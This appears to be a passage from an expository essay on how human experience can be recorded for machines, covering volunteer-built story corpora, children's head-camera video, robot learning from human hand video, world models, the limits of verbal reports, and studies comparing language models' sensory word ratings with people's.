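Singh and Barry tried to collect script-like knowledge without programmers by inviting volunteers to tell and explain everyday stories on a website called Open Mind Experiences. They reasoned that people learn from early childhood to recall their experiences and order them as stories, so volunteers should find storytelling easier than listing facts. They tested the site only in a preliminary user study, which is too little to show whether a machine could learn much from the material collected.

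A related project, LifeNet, turned volunteers' knowledge into first-person statements. *Giving Computers Common Sense* (Singh, 2005) describes it as a network of 100,000 statements such as "I feel hungry" and "I am at the doctor". Its 400,000 links record how statements relate to one another, at the same moment and from one moment to the next. If someone says, "I ate some old sushi yesterday. Maybe I should go to the doctor," the program can infer that the speaker probably feels sick now. The "I" in these statements refers to an imaginary typical person, and putting a fact in the first person does not give the machine the experience it describes.

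Singh's group also tried to connect such networks to recordings of real life, using an apartment full of sensors and the mobile phones of 100 people around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one trial, a program had to identify the topic of a conversation about what to get for lunch. The speech recogniser had garbled the conversation so badly that militias and the NAFTA pact appeared in the transcript. From the words alone, the program's guesses included "talk with someone far away" and "buy beer". When it was also told that the speakers were in a cafeteria, its best guess was "eat in fast food restaurant". Information about where people are and what they are doing can evidently make up for much missing language.

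### Max breaks the vase

Scripts describe what usually happens, whereas the Human eXperience Project, which Weltman planned before he built his comic-strip software, was meant to collect single events along with what the people in them feel and want. In *Human XP*, Weltman (2009) proposed that thousands of volunteers build animated scenes in a three-dimensional virtual world. His sample scene is about Max, an imaginary boy from a middle-class American family. Weltman had a six-year-old in mind because children of that age can follow simple stories and their lives require less detail. Beside each frame of the scene is a "maxometer", a chart of Max's body and brain that shows unpleasant feelings in grey and pleasant ones in pink, with a slider for the strength of each.

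| What happens | What Max feels |
|---|---|
| Max sits in the living room with nothing to do | Boredom, which is unpleasant |
| He notices a vase | Curiosity, fairly pleasant and a little above medium strength |
| He grasps the vase | The pleasant touch of the ceramic in his hands, and excitement |
| He lifts it and lets go, and it smashes on the floor | Great fun |

The volunteer who makes a scene supplies only the feelings that Max attends to, since these explain what he does. When he runs to the bathroom, the chart should include the feeling in his bladder, but it can usually leave out the feeling of the floor under his feet. Volunteers also label the objects and any parts a first-grader would know about, such as a chair's legs but not its hinges.

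A scene like this contains information that hardly anyone would write down as facts, such as how big a vase is compared with a boy and how long it takes to drop one. The volunteer has to guess what Max is feeling, but that may be good enough for common sense, much of which consists of guesses that most people share. Where a scene ends also affects what a program can learn from it. This one ends before a parent comes in, so a program that learned from it alone could conclude that breaking vases is a good way to relieve boredom. It is a question about values whether a scene that included the parent would teach the program that Max did something wrong or only that parents get angry.

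Weltman wanted the software to prompt volunteers to explain the actions in a scene. Max is sitting down when the vase story begins and then walks over to the vase, so a natural question is "Why does Max stand up?" The answer is that he wants the vase and can't reach it from where he is. Replacing Max with any person and the vase with any object gives a general rule along these lines:

If a person is sitting and wants an object that is out of reach, then the person stands up.

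The rule has exceptions, such as when people at a dinner table ask someone to pass the salt. Cyc is full of default rules like this, but this one comes from a story. The story makes the rule easy to notice, whereas few people would think of it if asked to list facts about standing up.

Weltman's proposal is based on one sample scene, so it can't show whether ordinary people would do this well or whether the resulting rules would help a program understand a new story. Building a collection the size of Cyc would also take millions of volunteers if each contributed ten rules.

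### A child's head camera

A camera avoids most of this labour, because it records events without anyone having to describe them. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video included 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults speaking to the child. The study trained a small network in the same way as CLIP, using the words spoken at the time as each frame's caption.

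Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's own life, the network chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A copy trained on the same material with the frames and utterances shuffled scored only 26.7%, so the network must have learned from what the child saw and heard together. CLIP, which was trained on far more pictures, scored 66.7%. On pictures of single objects against a white background, which looked nothing like the child's home, the network scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%.

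This showed that some word meanings can be learned from one child's recordings without any built-in knowledge of language. As Vong and colleagues point out, the video covers only about 1% of the child's waking hours and leaves out what he did with his body. The network also learned from still frames. It treated a film of a ball rolling under a sofa as a set of separate images, so it learned what balls look like but not how they move.

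Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children, using speech recognition software instead of human transcribers. On a harder test with 41 words, networks trained on video from two of the children reached 51% and 49%, but the best network for the third reached 43%. After watching some of the videos, the researchers suspected that this child's parents often talked to each other about things that were out of view. For the first child, about 3.5 times as much video from the same home raised accuracy on the original test only from 61.6% to 63.2%, perhaps because the new hours contained the same rooms, toys and phrases.

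Other researchers remove irrelevant talk. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept only 138 of 478 hours from the same three children for its training set. It dropped clips that were very short, had unreliable transcripts, or had words that did not match the picture by another model's estimate. The network therefore learns from cleaner examples than any child gets, so its results test less directly what a child's experience can teach.

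### Robots that learn from human hands

Robots are a stricter test than networks that identify pictures, because a robot has to act on objects and either succeeds or fails at a task such as removing a bottle cap. Engineers usually teach a robot by steering it through a task many times by remote control, which is slow and expensive. People wearing cameras can demonstrate the same tasks much faster. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment called EgoMimic, in which an hour of recording yielded 1,400 demonstrations by people and 135 by robots. A robot trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, compared with 74 for a robot trained on three hours of robot data.

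The amount of human video has since grown quickly. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, factories and schools. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand in every frame, and the team converted these into movements of the wrist and of a robot hand with 22 joints. The model learned to predict these movements from the picture and a written instruction. It then trained on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at similar tables in front of the same cameras. Finally, it trained on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The test tasks included rolling up a shirt, sliding one card off a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average success rate was 54% higher than for a model trained without the first two stages.

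More video led to better robots in a fairly regular way. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), EgoScale's average score for completing tasks rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. *HumanScale* (2026) reports a similar trend between 100 and 5,000 hours and describes it by the formula

L = a − b ln(D)

where L is the error in predicting a robot's movements, D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results. Each doubling of the hours reduces the error by the same amount, b ln 2. Going from 2,500 to 5,000 hours therefore helps only as much as going from 100 to 200 did. The formula cannot hold for ever, since the error would eventually fall below zero, but the trend had not levelled off at 5,000 hours.

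Gains like these could come from extra robot data or longer training instead of the human video. An experiment in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and training length constant while increasing the human video in four steps from nothing to 7,831 hours. The robots' success rate rose at every step.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, used up to 50,000 hours of human video, and they mention another model trained on a million. When they changed the tablecloth and the lighting, robots trained without human video succeeded in 2.5% of attempts at four tasks, while robots trained on the full collection succeeded in 67.5%. In simulations, adding new kinds of tasks and places along with the hours helped more than adding hours alone. People's recordings seem to be useful largely because they come from many kitchens and workshops. This would also explain why more video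 of one child's home did so little for word learning.

Even the best of these robots are far less skilled than a person. Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data and tested the result on 20 real tasks without further practice. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. Robot data is also still necessary. In another project, described in *HubEgo-100K*, robots trained partly on human recordings succeeded 68.5% of the time in unfamiliar places, nearly four times the rate with robot data alone, but they performed worse when the share of human data was too large.

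Robots trained on the video collection that Ma and colleagues built receive little information about the person in the video. The action at each moment consists of 16 numbers, eight for each hand: three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The last number usually comes from the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If 2 centimetres counted as closed and 10 as open, a distance of 6 would be recorded as 0.5. The researchers also removed stretches in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped about or little moved. Together with their selection of sources, this reduced about 104,000 hours to 50,000. The filtering would probably discard a minute in which a cook stands still, deciding whether the sauce needs salt.

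### Trajectories and world models

A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions in the order in which they occurred:

o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃, …

Here o₁ is what the sensors register at the first moment and a₁ is what the person or machine then does. Some trajectories also contain a number rating the outcome. The observations and actions can come from recordings of people, in which case the trajectory is represented experience. They can also come from a machine's own interaction, and machines can improve by learning from these trajectories.

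A world model is a program that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. If f stands for the model, its prediction is f(oₜ, aₜ), and the usual way to train it is to adjust f so as to make the average of

‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ)‖²

as small as possible over all the steps in the data. The double bars stand for the distance between what happened and what the model predicted. Nobody has to label anything, because the next observation serves as the answer.

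Suppose a hand holds a cup 80 centimetres above the floor and lets go, and a sensor measures the cup's height and speed every tenth of a second.

| Time (s) | Height (cm) | Downward speed (cm/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 80.0 | 0 | Release |
| 0.1 | 75.1 | 98 | None |
| 0.2 | 60.4 | 196 | None |
| 0.3 | 35.9 | 294 | None |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 392 | None |

Before training, the model might predict that a released cup stays at 80 centimetres. It drops to 75.1, so the squared error in height is 4.9², or about 24. If the hand had kept hold of the cup, the same prediction would have been right, so the model needs the action as well as the observation. After enough examples, it should come close to the rule that an unsupported cup's next height is its present height, minus a tenth of its speed, minus 4.9. At 0.1 seconds this gives 75.1 − 9.8 − 4.9, which is 60.4, as in the table. The model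 need not store the rule in this form, or in any form a person could read.

The cup's speed matters as well as its height, because height alone can't distinguish a cup falling past 60.4 centimetres from one held there. A single photograph has the same limitation, so world models that learn from video need at least two frames or some other clue about movement.

Once trained, the model can take its own predictions as input and simulate the whole fall without anyone dropping another cup. A robot could use this to compare holding on with letting go before it does either. But errors add up. If the model's rule is off by half a centimetre at each step, its prediction will be off by two centimetres after four steps, and real models make errors in thousands of pixels at once.

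Predicting what happens when the cup hits the floor is harder. Suppose that half of all such cups break, and that the sensor reports 1 for a whole cup and 0 for a broken one. A model that always predicts 1, or always predicts 0, has an average squared error of 0.5. Always predicting 0.5 reduces the error to 0.25, so training pushes the model towards an answer that is never true. A model that predicts pictures would similarly produce a blur of whole cup and fragments. A model can avoid this by predicting several possible futures with a probability for each, but this makes it harder to train.

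### A world model from children's video

Children's head-camera recordings don't include what the children's muscles were doing, so a model cannot learn from them in quite this way. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute. The model is given one full frame of video and 10% of another frame from up to half a second later, which is about 100 of its 1,024 small square patches, and has to fill in the rest. It can copy what things look like from the full frame, but it has to work out what has moved, and where, from those few patches.

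After training, a small change to the patches can represent an action. For example, someone can move a single patch on the handle of a cup and have the model predict the rest of the picture. If the whole cup moves in the prediction while the table stays still, the model has in effect treated the cup as one object, though nobody labelled a cup for it. Aw and colleagues used similar methods to get the model to track movement and estimate distances.

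The model was trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children between about five months and five years old, or roughly three months of waking life. It was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It also scored close to perfect on most parts of a test about hands and objects, such as what happens to something when a hand removes its support. A version trained on just 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the recordings only once and in order of the child's age. V-JEPA 2, a larger-scale video model, also did very well on the test about hands and objects after its usual training, but not after training on the children's video.

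The physical test is fairly lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what happened than the starting picture was. It also covers only a fraction of a second. It does not test whether the model predicts that a heavy object will be harder to push, or whether it represents a ball as still existing after it rolls behind a sofa, which would take a longer memory. Aw and colleagues add that the model learns no words or named categories, and that its predictions become blurry when the future is uncertain, for the reason shown by the cup on the floor.

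Models seem to learn less about the physical world from the words in such recordings than from the pictures, at least in these amounts. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that language models trained on transcripts from the same collection of children's videos got better at grammar with more transcripts, but showed little or no sign of learning on a test of world knowledge. The two projects used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough. The difference is plausible, though, because adults rarely explain to a toddler that a cup will fall if someone takes away the table.

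World models for robots come closer to the textbook definition, because their training data includes actions. Ma and colleagues built models that predict future video along with hand movements. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) describes other work that uses first-person video to predict what a person will see while navigating, moving their whole body or handling objects. Most of these models predict only sights and movements, though Ma and colleagues mention one recent system that predicts touch too.

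### What each form includes

| | Sensation | Action | Intention | Emotion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant script | None | Named | One stated reason | Pleasure, by name only | The next step in the chain |
| Max and the vase | A volunteer's guess | Drawn and labelled | Annotated | A volunteer's guess | Until the scene ends |
| Child's head camera | Sight and sound | If in view | Not labelled | Not labelled | If in view |
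| Human video for robots | Mostly sight | Position and opening of the hands | At most a caption | None | If in view |
| Trajectory of the cup | Height and speed | Hold or release | None | None | The next observation |

People have to supply the intentions and emotions, while instruments are much better at recording movement and its results. A film of Max would show exactly how the vase fell but might not show that he was bored, while annotations alone would include his boredom but not which way the pieces flew. It would be natural to give a program both, and a recording with comments has an advantage over a separate story and film because its words and pictures are already matched in time. This solves part of Goertzel's problem of connecting what a machine is told with what it observes.

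Video with captions is a modest version of this combination, and people who train robots already have a lot of it. But the captions mostly describe what the hands are doing. "Picks up a cup" is correct whether a man wants coffee or is about to throw the cup at the wall. A language model wrote the captions for about 41,000 of the 50,000 hours that Ma and colleagues used, and it had no access to what the people in the videos intended.

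## What is lost when experience is recorded?

If someone had asked the man with the cup what he was about to do, the caption could have included his answer. Engineers can fill many gaps in a record by asking more questions, adding sensors or recording more people. Other losses might remain however much they recorded, and only those would limit what a machine could get from represented experience.

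### What people leave out

A woman telling a friend how to fry an egg says to heat the oil, add the egg and wait for the white to set, but she doesn't mention cracking the shell. People leave out what they expect the listener to know, so a machine that learns from their instructions gets the least information about what everyone takes for granted.

A film of her cooking would include the shell. It would leave out the heat of the pan and the smell by which she knows the oil is too hot, but a thermometer and a chemical sensor could record those. Questions help too, which is why Weltman wanted his software to ask why Max stands up. Gaps are hard to notice because the people who check the record take the same things for granted. Tests can reveal them, because if a robot puts a whole egg in the pan, it is obvious that nobody told it to remove the shell. Omissions can therefore mostly be fixed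 with effort, though Cyc's history suggests that there will be a great many.

### How much a report can carry

Someone who tried to record everything about an experience would still fail. *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino et al., 2023) explains why using information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. It treats the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability, or how hard it is to put into words, as the amount of information lost on the way to a memory or a report.

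The amount of information, or entropy, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers it takes to say which of several possibilities occurred. If X is the experience and p(x) is the probability of each possibility, then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

When someone turns X into a report Y, the loss is whatever remains uncertain about X after hearing Y:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the information the report gives about the experience. Suppose a taster can distinguish eight degrees of sourness in apples, all equally likely. Three yes-or-no answers identify the degree, so H(X) is 3 bits. If the taster says only "sour" or "mild", and each word covers four degrees, the report conveys 1 bit and loses 2.

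Ji and colleagues argue that some of the loss happens in the brain, before anyone speaks. Activity in a network of neurons tends to settle into stable patterns called attractors, much as a marble dropped into an egg carton rolls into a hollow. For example, people see the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box, in either of two positions but never in a mixture of the two. On this account, working memory, which holds what someone has in mind for a few seconds, settles in the same way, and people can report only the settled pattern. Many different sequences of activity end in the same pattern, so the pattern contains less information than the activity that led to it. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, people who briefly saw an array of letters could report only about four, though for a moment their visual memory held information about the rest.

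Putting the settled pattern into words loses more. "I saw a fat cat" leaves out the cat's colour, size and pose. Nor can the words restore what memory has already lost. If S is the experience, A the settled pattern and M the message, then

H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A)

Philosophers disagree about how much of this is a loss of *experience*. Some hold that people are conscious of far more than they can report, and others that consciousness is no richer than working memory. On the second view, Sperling's participants may never have been conscious of the letters they couldn't name. On either view, they would lose detail when they put what they did see into words.

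A longer report can convey more of an experience, but its length limits how much information it can carry. With an alphabet of 256 characters, each character carries at most 8 bits, so a page of 3,000 characters carries at most 24,000 bits. The state of a brain depends on up to 100 billion neurons, though most of them probably have little to do with the taste of an apple. Ji and colleagues think a complete description is possible in principle, because they treat an experience as a finite amount of information. A speaker could not supply that description, because they can describe only the pattern that brain activity settles into, but a device that recorded the activity before it settled might. Current brain scanners combine the signals of many thousands of neurons, and electrodes that record single neurons reach only a tiny fraction of them.

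What a report conveys also depends on the listener. A friend's name contains no information about the friend's face, but it can bring back a detailed pattern for the face. The word "lemon" may work the same way for anyone who has bitten into one. It can't bring anything back in a machine that has stored nothing about lemons.

To measure how well a listener, Bob, could reconstruct the experience of a speaker, Alice, Ji and colleagues use the length of the shortest computer program that would do it. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Entropy would be misleading here. If Bob happened to think of Beethoven whenever Alice talked about tennis, his thoughts would predict hers very well, yet they would be nothing like hers. Slightly simplified, the result is

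average K(s | m, Bob) ≤ H(S | m) + K(Alice | Bob) + c

The left side is the length of the program that reconstructs Alice's experience s from her message m and a full description of how Bob's brain behaves. On the right, H(S | m) is the uncertainty that remains about her experience given her message. K(Alice | Bob) is the length of the shortest program that turns the description of Bob's brain into a description of Alice's, and c is a constant.

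This fits the common impression that people who resemble us understand us best. But the formula only limits how much a listener who resembles Alice can miss beyond what her words left open. It does not show that a very different listener must miss a lot. Nobody knows how large these quantities are for real people, since no program can compute K in general.

### Bodies that do not match

Ji and colleagues give the example of a listener born blind who hears Alice describe seeing red. A machine's body may differ from Alice's much more than the listener's does. A recording of someone lifting a cup shows the gap between thumb and finger, which can guide a robot hand but is useless to a robot that picks things up by suction. The suction robot could still learn from the recording that the cup went from the table to a shelf and stayed upright. Records of what people achieve therefore carry over to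 other bodies more easily than records of how they move.

People whose senses differ can also share emotional associations. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* compared the emotions that people with and without this condition link to colours. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 for colour names and 0.80 for colour patches. The exception was purple, where the correlations were only 0.07 for the word and 0.09 for the patch. Language could explain much of the agreement, as it could for the people blind from an early age who told Barilari and colleagues that red is heavier than yellow.

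However, all these people had emotions to link with the colours. A robot with heatproof fingers could learn from films that cooks jerk their hands away from hot pans, and even that they hate the sensation, but copying the movement would do the robot no good. Sensors for touch and temperature would make its body more like a cook's, but they would not by themselves make anything bad for the robot in the way a burn is bad for a cook.

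### Whose experience is recorded

If ten people love durian and rate it 5, and ten others can't bear it and rate it 0, the average is 2.5, which describes none of them. The same problem has been measured in colour vision. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) took the human judgements from their comparison with GPT-4 and applied the same matching method to pairs of 128-person groups.

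When both groups had typical vision, the method matched 51% of the colours correctly on average, and when both were colour-blind it matched 57%. When one group had typical vision and the other was colour-blind, it matched 3.8%, little better than the 1.1% expected by chance. An average over everyone would therefore combine two mismatched structures.

The structure that GPT-4 reproduced so well came from people with typical vision. In their earlier study, Kawakita and colleagues found relatively low correlations between GPT-4's judgements and those of colour-blind people. If a colour-blind electrician asked such a model which two wires would be easy to tell apart, he might get advice suited to people with typical vision unless he mentioned his colour blindness.

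Individuals may differ even within one group, but no participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing two individuals reliably would take more than 4,000 judgements from each.

Differences between cultures are harder to measure. Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, in *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025), object to treating experience as universal and warn that language models may obscure differences in how cultures understand the world. They want people's experience to influence a system throughout its development. For a chatbot that people turn to in distress, this would include the experience of health workers who have dealt with many emotional crises.

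Recording more kinds of people helps most if the record also includes who and where they are. A film of someone immediately handing back an identical gift shows an insult in the society that Bourdieu studied, but elsewhere it might show a fair swap. With enough records labelled this way, a machine could learn many of the differences. However large the collection, designers would still have to decide what the machine should assume about a user it knows nothing about, because the people who appear most often in the records are not necessarily the right default.

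### Consent and privacy

Recording more people more closely would reduce several of these losses, but it would also intrude further into their lives. A man who agrees to wear a head camera for a year can consent only for himself, but the camera also films his wife, his plumber, and the card number of the customer ahead of him at the chemist's. Parents have to consent for small children, and a child whose first words helped to train a network may object at eighteen. Written records can also include people who never consented, as when a widow's diary describes her husband's last illness and her sister's unkindness.

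Collectors can blur faces and remove names, but friends may still recognise a voice or a kitchen, and blurring a face removes one of the best clues to what someone feels. Collectors can also let people switch off the camera or delete what they regret. It is right to give people this control, but it biases the record. People will tend to delete the quarrels and the crying, so a machine trained on the rest will learn from households that look unusually calm.

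Better sensors make the privacy problem worse, because measurements of someone's gaze and heartbeat could reveal an illness or an attraction that the person has told nobody about. Consent is also difficult to withdraw after training. Removing a film's influence from a model is much harder than deleting the film from an archive, and models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Animated scenes like Weltman's avoid most of these risks, but they record what volunteers imagine instead of what happened.

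### What a film cannot show

Suppose two women walk along a path with cameras on their heads, and a dog trots towards them. The two films are nearly identical, but one woman is thinking about lunch, while the other, who was bitten by a dog when she was six, notices only this dog's teeth. The films don't record what each woman noticed, wanted or feared, so someone has to add it, as with Max's boredom.

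Sensors can supply some of this. An eye tracker would show that the second woman never looked away from the dog, and a monitor would show her heart racing, though a steep path might also cause that. Asking her afterwards would settle most doubts, but people do not always know what an experience was like for them.

In *AI Safety* (2018), the mathematician Edward Frenkel describes taking the entrance exam in mathematics at Moscow State University in 1984, when he was 16. Examiners there deliberately failed applicants with Jewish-sounding names, and two examiners questioned him for more than four hours. He remembered every detail and later published an account, but he remembered it "from the third-person perspective" and told himself that it had not shaken his confidence. He did not feel the pain until thirty years later. He traces his dread of public speaking and his harsh reactions to careless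 remarks to that exam.

Frenkel tells the story to persuade AI researchers to examine themselves, since fears they are unaware of can influence what they build. He thinks science has neglected the first-person perspective, which he calls complementary to the third-person one. His experience shows that an accurate, detailed record can miss what mattered most to the person. It gives weaker support to the claim that no amount of third-person data could capture a first-person view, because he was able to describe the pain in print once he had felt it. A program with recordings of his anxious talks and his quarrels might also have detected signs of what the exam had done to him before he recognized it himself.

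In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel made the stronger claim. He argued that even a complete description of how a bat's brain processes echoes would not tell anyone what it is like to be a bat. *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness* replies that neural activity and experience are a single phenomenon that appears different from inside the system than from outside. Even if this is right, every recording gives the view from outside. Like Mary before she sees red, a machine with a complete record of the frightened woman's brain would have only a description of fear. To have the view from inside, it would have to enter a similar state itself. More sensors would improve the description but would not provide that view.

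### Same structure, different feeling

Even if a machine entered states arranged in the same pattern as ours, those states might feel different from ours, or not feel like anything. The best-known argument for this possibility comes from Locke, who imagined in 1689 that violets look to one man the way marigolds look to another, and vice versa. Both men call violets blue and marigolds yellow, because each learned the words by looking at the flowers, so neither could discover the difference.

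The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a simple modern version, the inverted spectrum. In it, the hues form a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow, and one person experiences each hue as another person experiences its opposite. The distances between hues are the same for both people. Both would judge red to be closer to orange than to green, so a dissimilarity matrix would not reveal the inversion.

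Real colours are not arranged symmetrically. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone with swapped hues would say that the most vivid blues were lighter, and other people would notice. There are also more distinguishable shades between blue and red than between yellow and green. These asymmetries would make a simple swap detectable in anyone whose vision is otherwise normal. Ned Block answers that the swapped-colour argument needs only some possible creature whose colours lack them. Sydney Shoemaker suggests a person who sees only black, white and grey, with light and dark reversed. The philosophers Hilbert and Kalderon reply that every possible space of qualities must be asymmetrical, in which case any swap would be detectable.

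Structuralists go further and hold that an experience, such as seeing red, is the experience it is because of its place among all the others. The philosopher Holger Lyre uses distances to illustrate how a place can be enough to identify something. If three objects are 3, 4 and 5 metres apart, each has a different pair of distances to the other two, so the distances identify all three. If they are all equally far apart, the distances identify none of them. On this view, red must look the same to any two people whose colour experiences have exactly the same irregular structure.

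The mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for such theories in 1928. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 could stand for distances between villages or differences between tastes. Unless we know what the relation is, we learn little more from a structure than how many things it contains. Lyre answers that some relations in space and time are preserved in the brain. When someone taps your arm in two places, one after the other, two different nerve fibres respond in the same order. The senses also overlap, as when a person sees a black surface in the sun and feels that it is hot. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) gives a different answer based on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which each experience has an internal structure. If that is correct, a table of similarities records only a consequence of what makes red look red.

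The dispute matters for machines because GPT-4's colour judgements have nearly the same structure as people's. Kawakita and colleagues regard a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience, and they do not claim that language models are conscious. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, also denies that a match shows that the models have conscious colour experiences. A structuralist can agree, because the theory is about which experience a creature has, if it has any, and does not imply that GPT-4 sees red.

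Researchers can use similarity tables without settling any of this. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) defends using them to find the parts of the brain involved in conscious experience. Activity in either of two visual areas, V1 and V4, reveals which colour a person is looking at. But only V4's patterns are arranged like the colour wheel, so V4 is the better candidate. An engineer could similarly use a table to predict which colours people will find alike.

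More data would improve those predictions and might reveal people whose colours are arranged differently, but it would not show whether a machine with a perfect table feels anything. This hardly matters for choosing a paint that customers will call brick red. But anyone who wants the machine to know what red looks like needs a theory of consciousness as well as a record, and the existing theories conflict.

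## How much human experience do language models recover from text?

Cameras and questionnaires capture little of what people experience. People have written down far more of it in diaries, recipes, reviews and novels, and language models learn from an enormous amount of this writing. The writing represents experience, and a model has only the words to recover that experience from.

Patterns in how people use words partly reflect what people sense and do. Suppose a model in training has to predict the next word of "She bit into the lemon and her face". "Puckered" is a better guess than "relaxed", because lemons are sour and people pull faces at sour things. The training text doesn't need to state either fact. People who have tasted lemons and vinegar write about them in similar ways, so a model that predicts their sentences well will tend to treat "lemon" and "vinegar" similarly.

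*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two results that support this idea. A 2021 study found that models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people arrange the colours themselves. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a small grid drawn in text characters and a few examples showing what a direction word such as "left" meant in that grid. The model could then use some related words, such as "right", that the examples had not covered. It had evidently already learned how directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough to connect them to a particular space.

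But there are other reasons to expect text to fall short besides people's habit of leaving out the obvious. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* compares language to a codebook whose entries get their content from the reader's senses, so a model without senses has to infer that content from neighbouring entries. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) argues mathematically that text-only systems learn an impoverished version of meaning, because what a speaker means depends on the situation as well as the words. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window or a complaint about the landlord. This is a serious problem for a bare transcript of conversation, but it matters less in a novel, where the author usually describes the situation.

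### Rating words as people do

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of words with those of four language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings for the senses and parts of the body came from the Lancaster norms, which were collected from 3,500 people. The human ratings for other aspects of meaning came from the Glasgow norms, in which 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. The two collections share 4,442 words.

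The models received almost the same instructions as the human raters. But ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body when the researchers asked how much it experienced things through the senses or by moving, so they asked how much "human beings" experience them that way. The answers are estimates of human experience, not reports of the model's own.

GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are had a rank correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, and GPT-3.5's had one of 0.90. GPT-4 also reached 0.93 for how concrete a word is and 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine. Its correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for the hand and arm (0.66), even though these were among its better results on the Lancaster scales, which cover the senses and bodily action. GPT-4 also had a lower correlation outside those scales, at 0.64 for how exciting a word is.

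These figures are hard to judge without knowing how closely people agree with one another. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore tested whether each model agreed with an individual person less closely than another person would. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

| | Non-sensorimotor scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Parts of the body (of 5) |
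|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 agreed with individual people on touch, sight, and the hand and arm more closely than those people agreed with one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has learned from millions of writers may give something like an average opinion, and an average usually predicts one person's ratings better than a second person's ratings do. But that advantage applies to every column, so it does not explain why the numbers fall from left to right.

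The researchers also compared dissimilarity matrices built from the models' and people's ratings. The OpenAI models' correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement involving parts of the body. For the Google models, the correlations for the senses and for movement were both more than 0.2 lower than for the non-sensorimotor scales.

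Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may arise because people write less about how they move, or because concepts of action depend more on having a body. The adults born with missing or shortened arms learned about arm movements by watching them, which gives some support to the first explanation.

### Do pictures close the gap?

OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well as text, but GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. If training on images helps, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to sight. In people's ratings, sight has a correlation of 0.69 with ease of imagining and 0.01 with taste. Across all 18 scales, the strength of a scale's correlation with sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Performance on touch also improved, perhaps because people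 can often see that something is rough or furry.

However, the companies changed much else between these models, and Xu, Peng and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. They also tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that models struggle with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so the result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without pictures.

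Newer models have largely caught up on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 things, including colour, touch, emotion and movement. The answers of the best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's answers, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. The table shows five of the models. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B is a small text-only model, and Qwen3-VL 8B is a version that also learned from images.

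| | All scales | Senses | Movement | Emotion and thought | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
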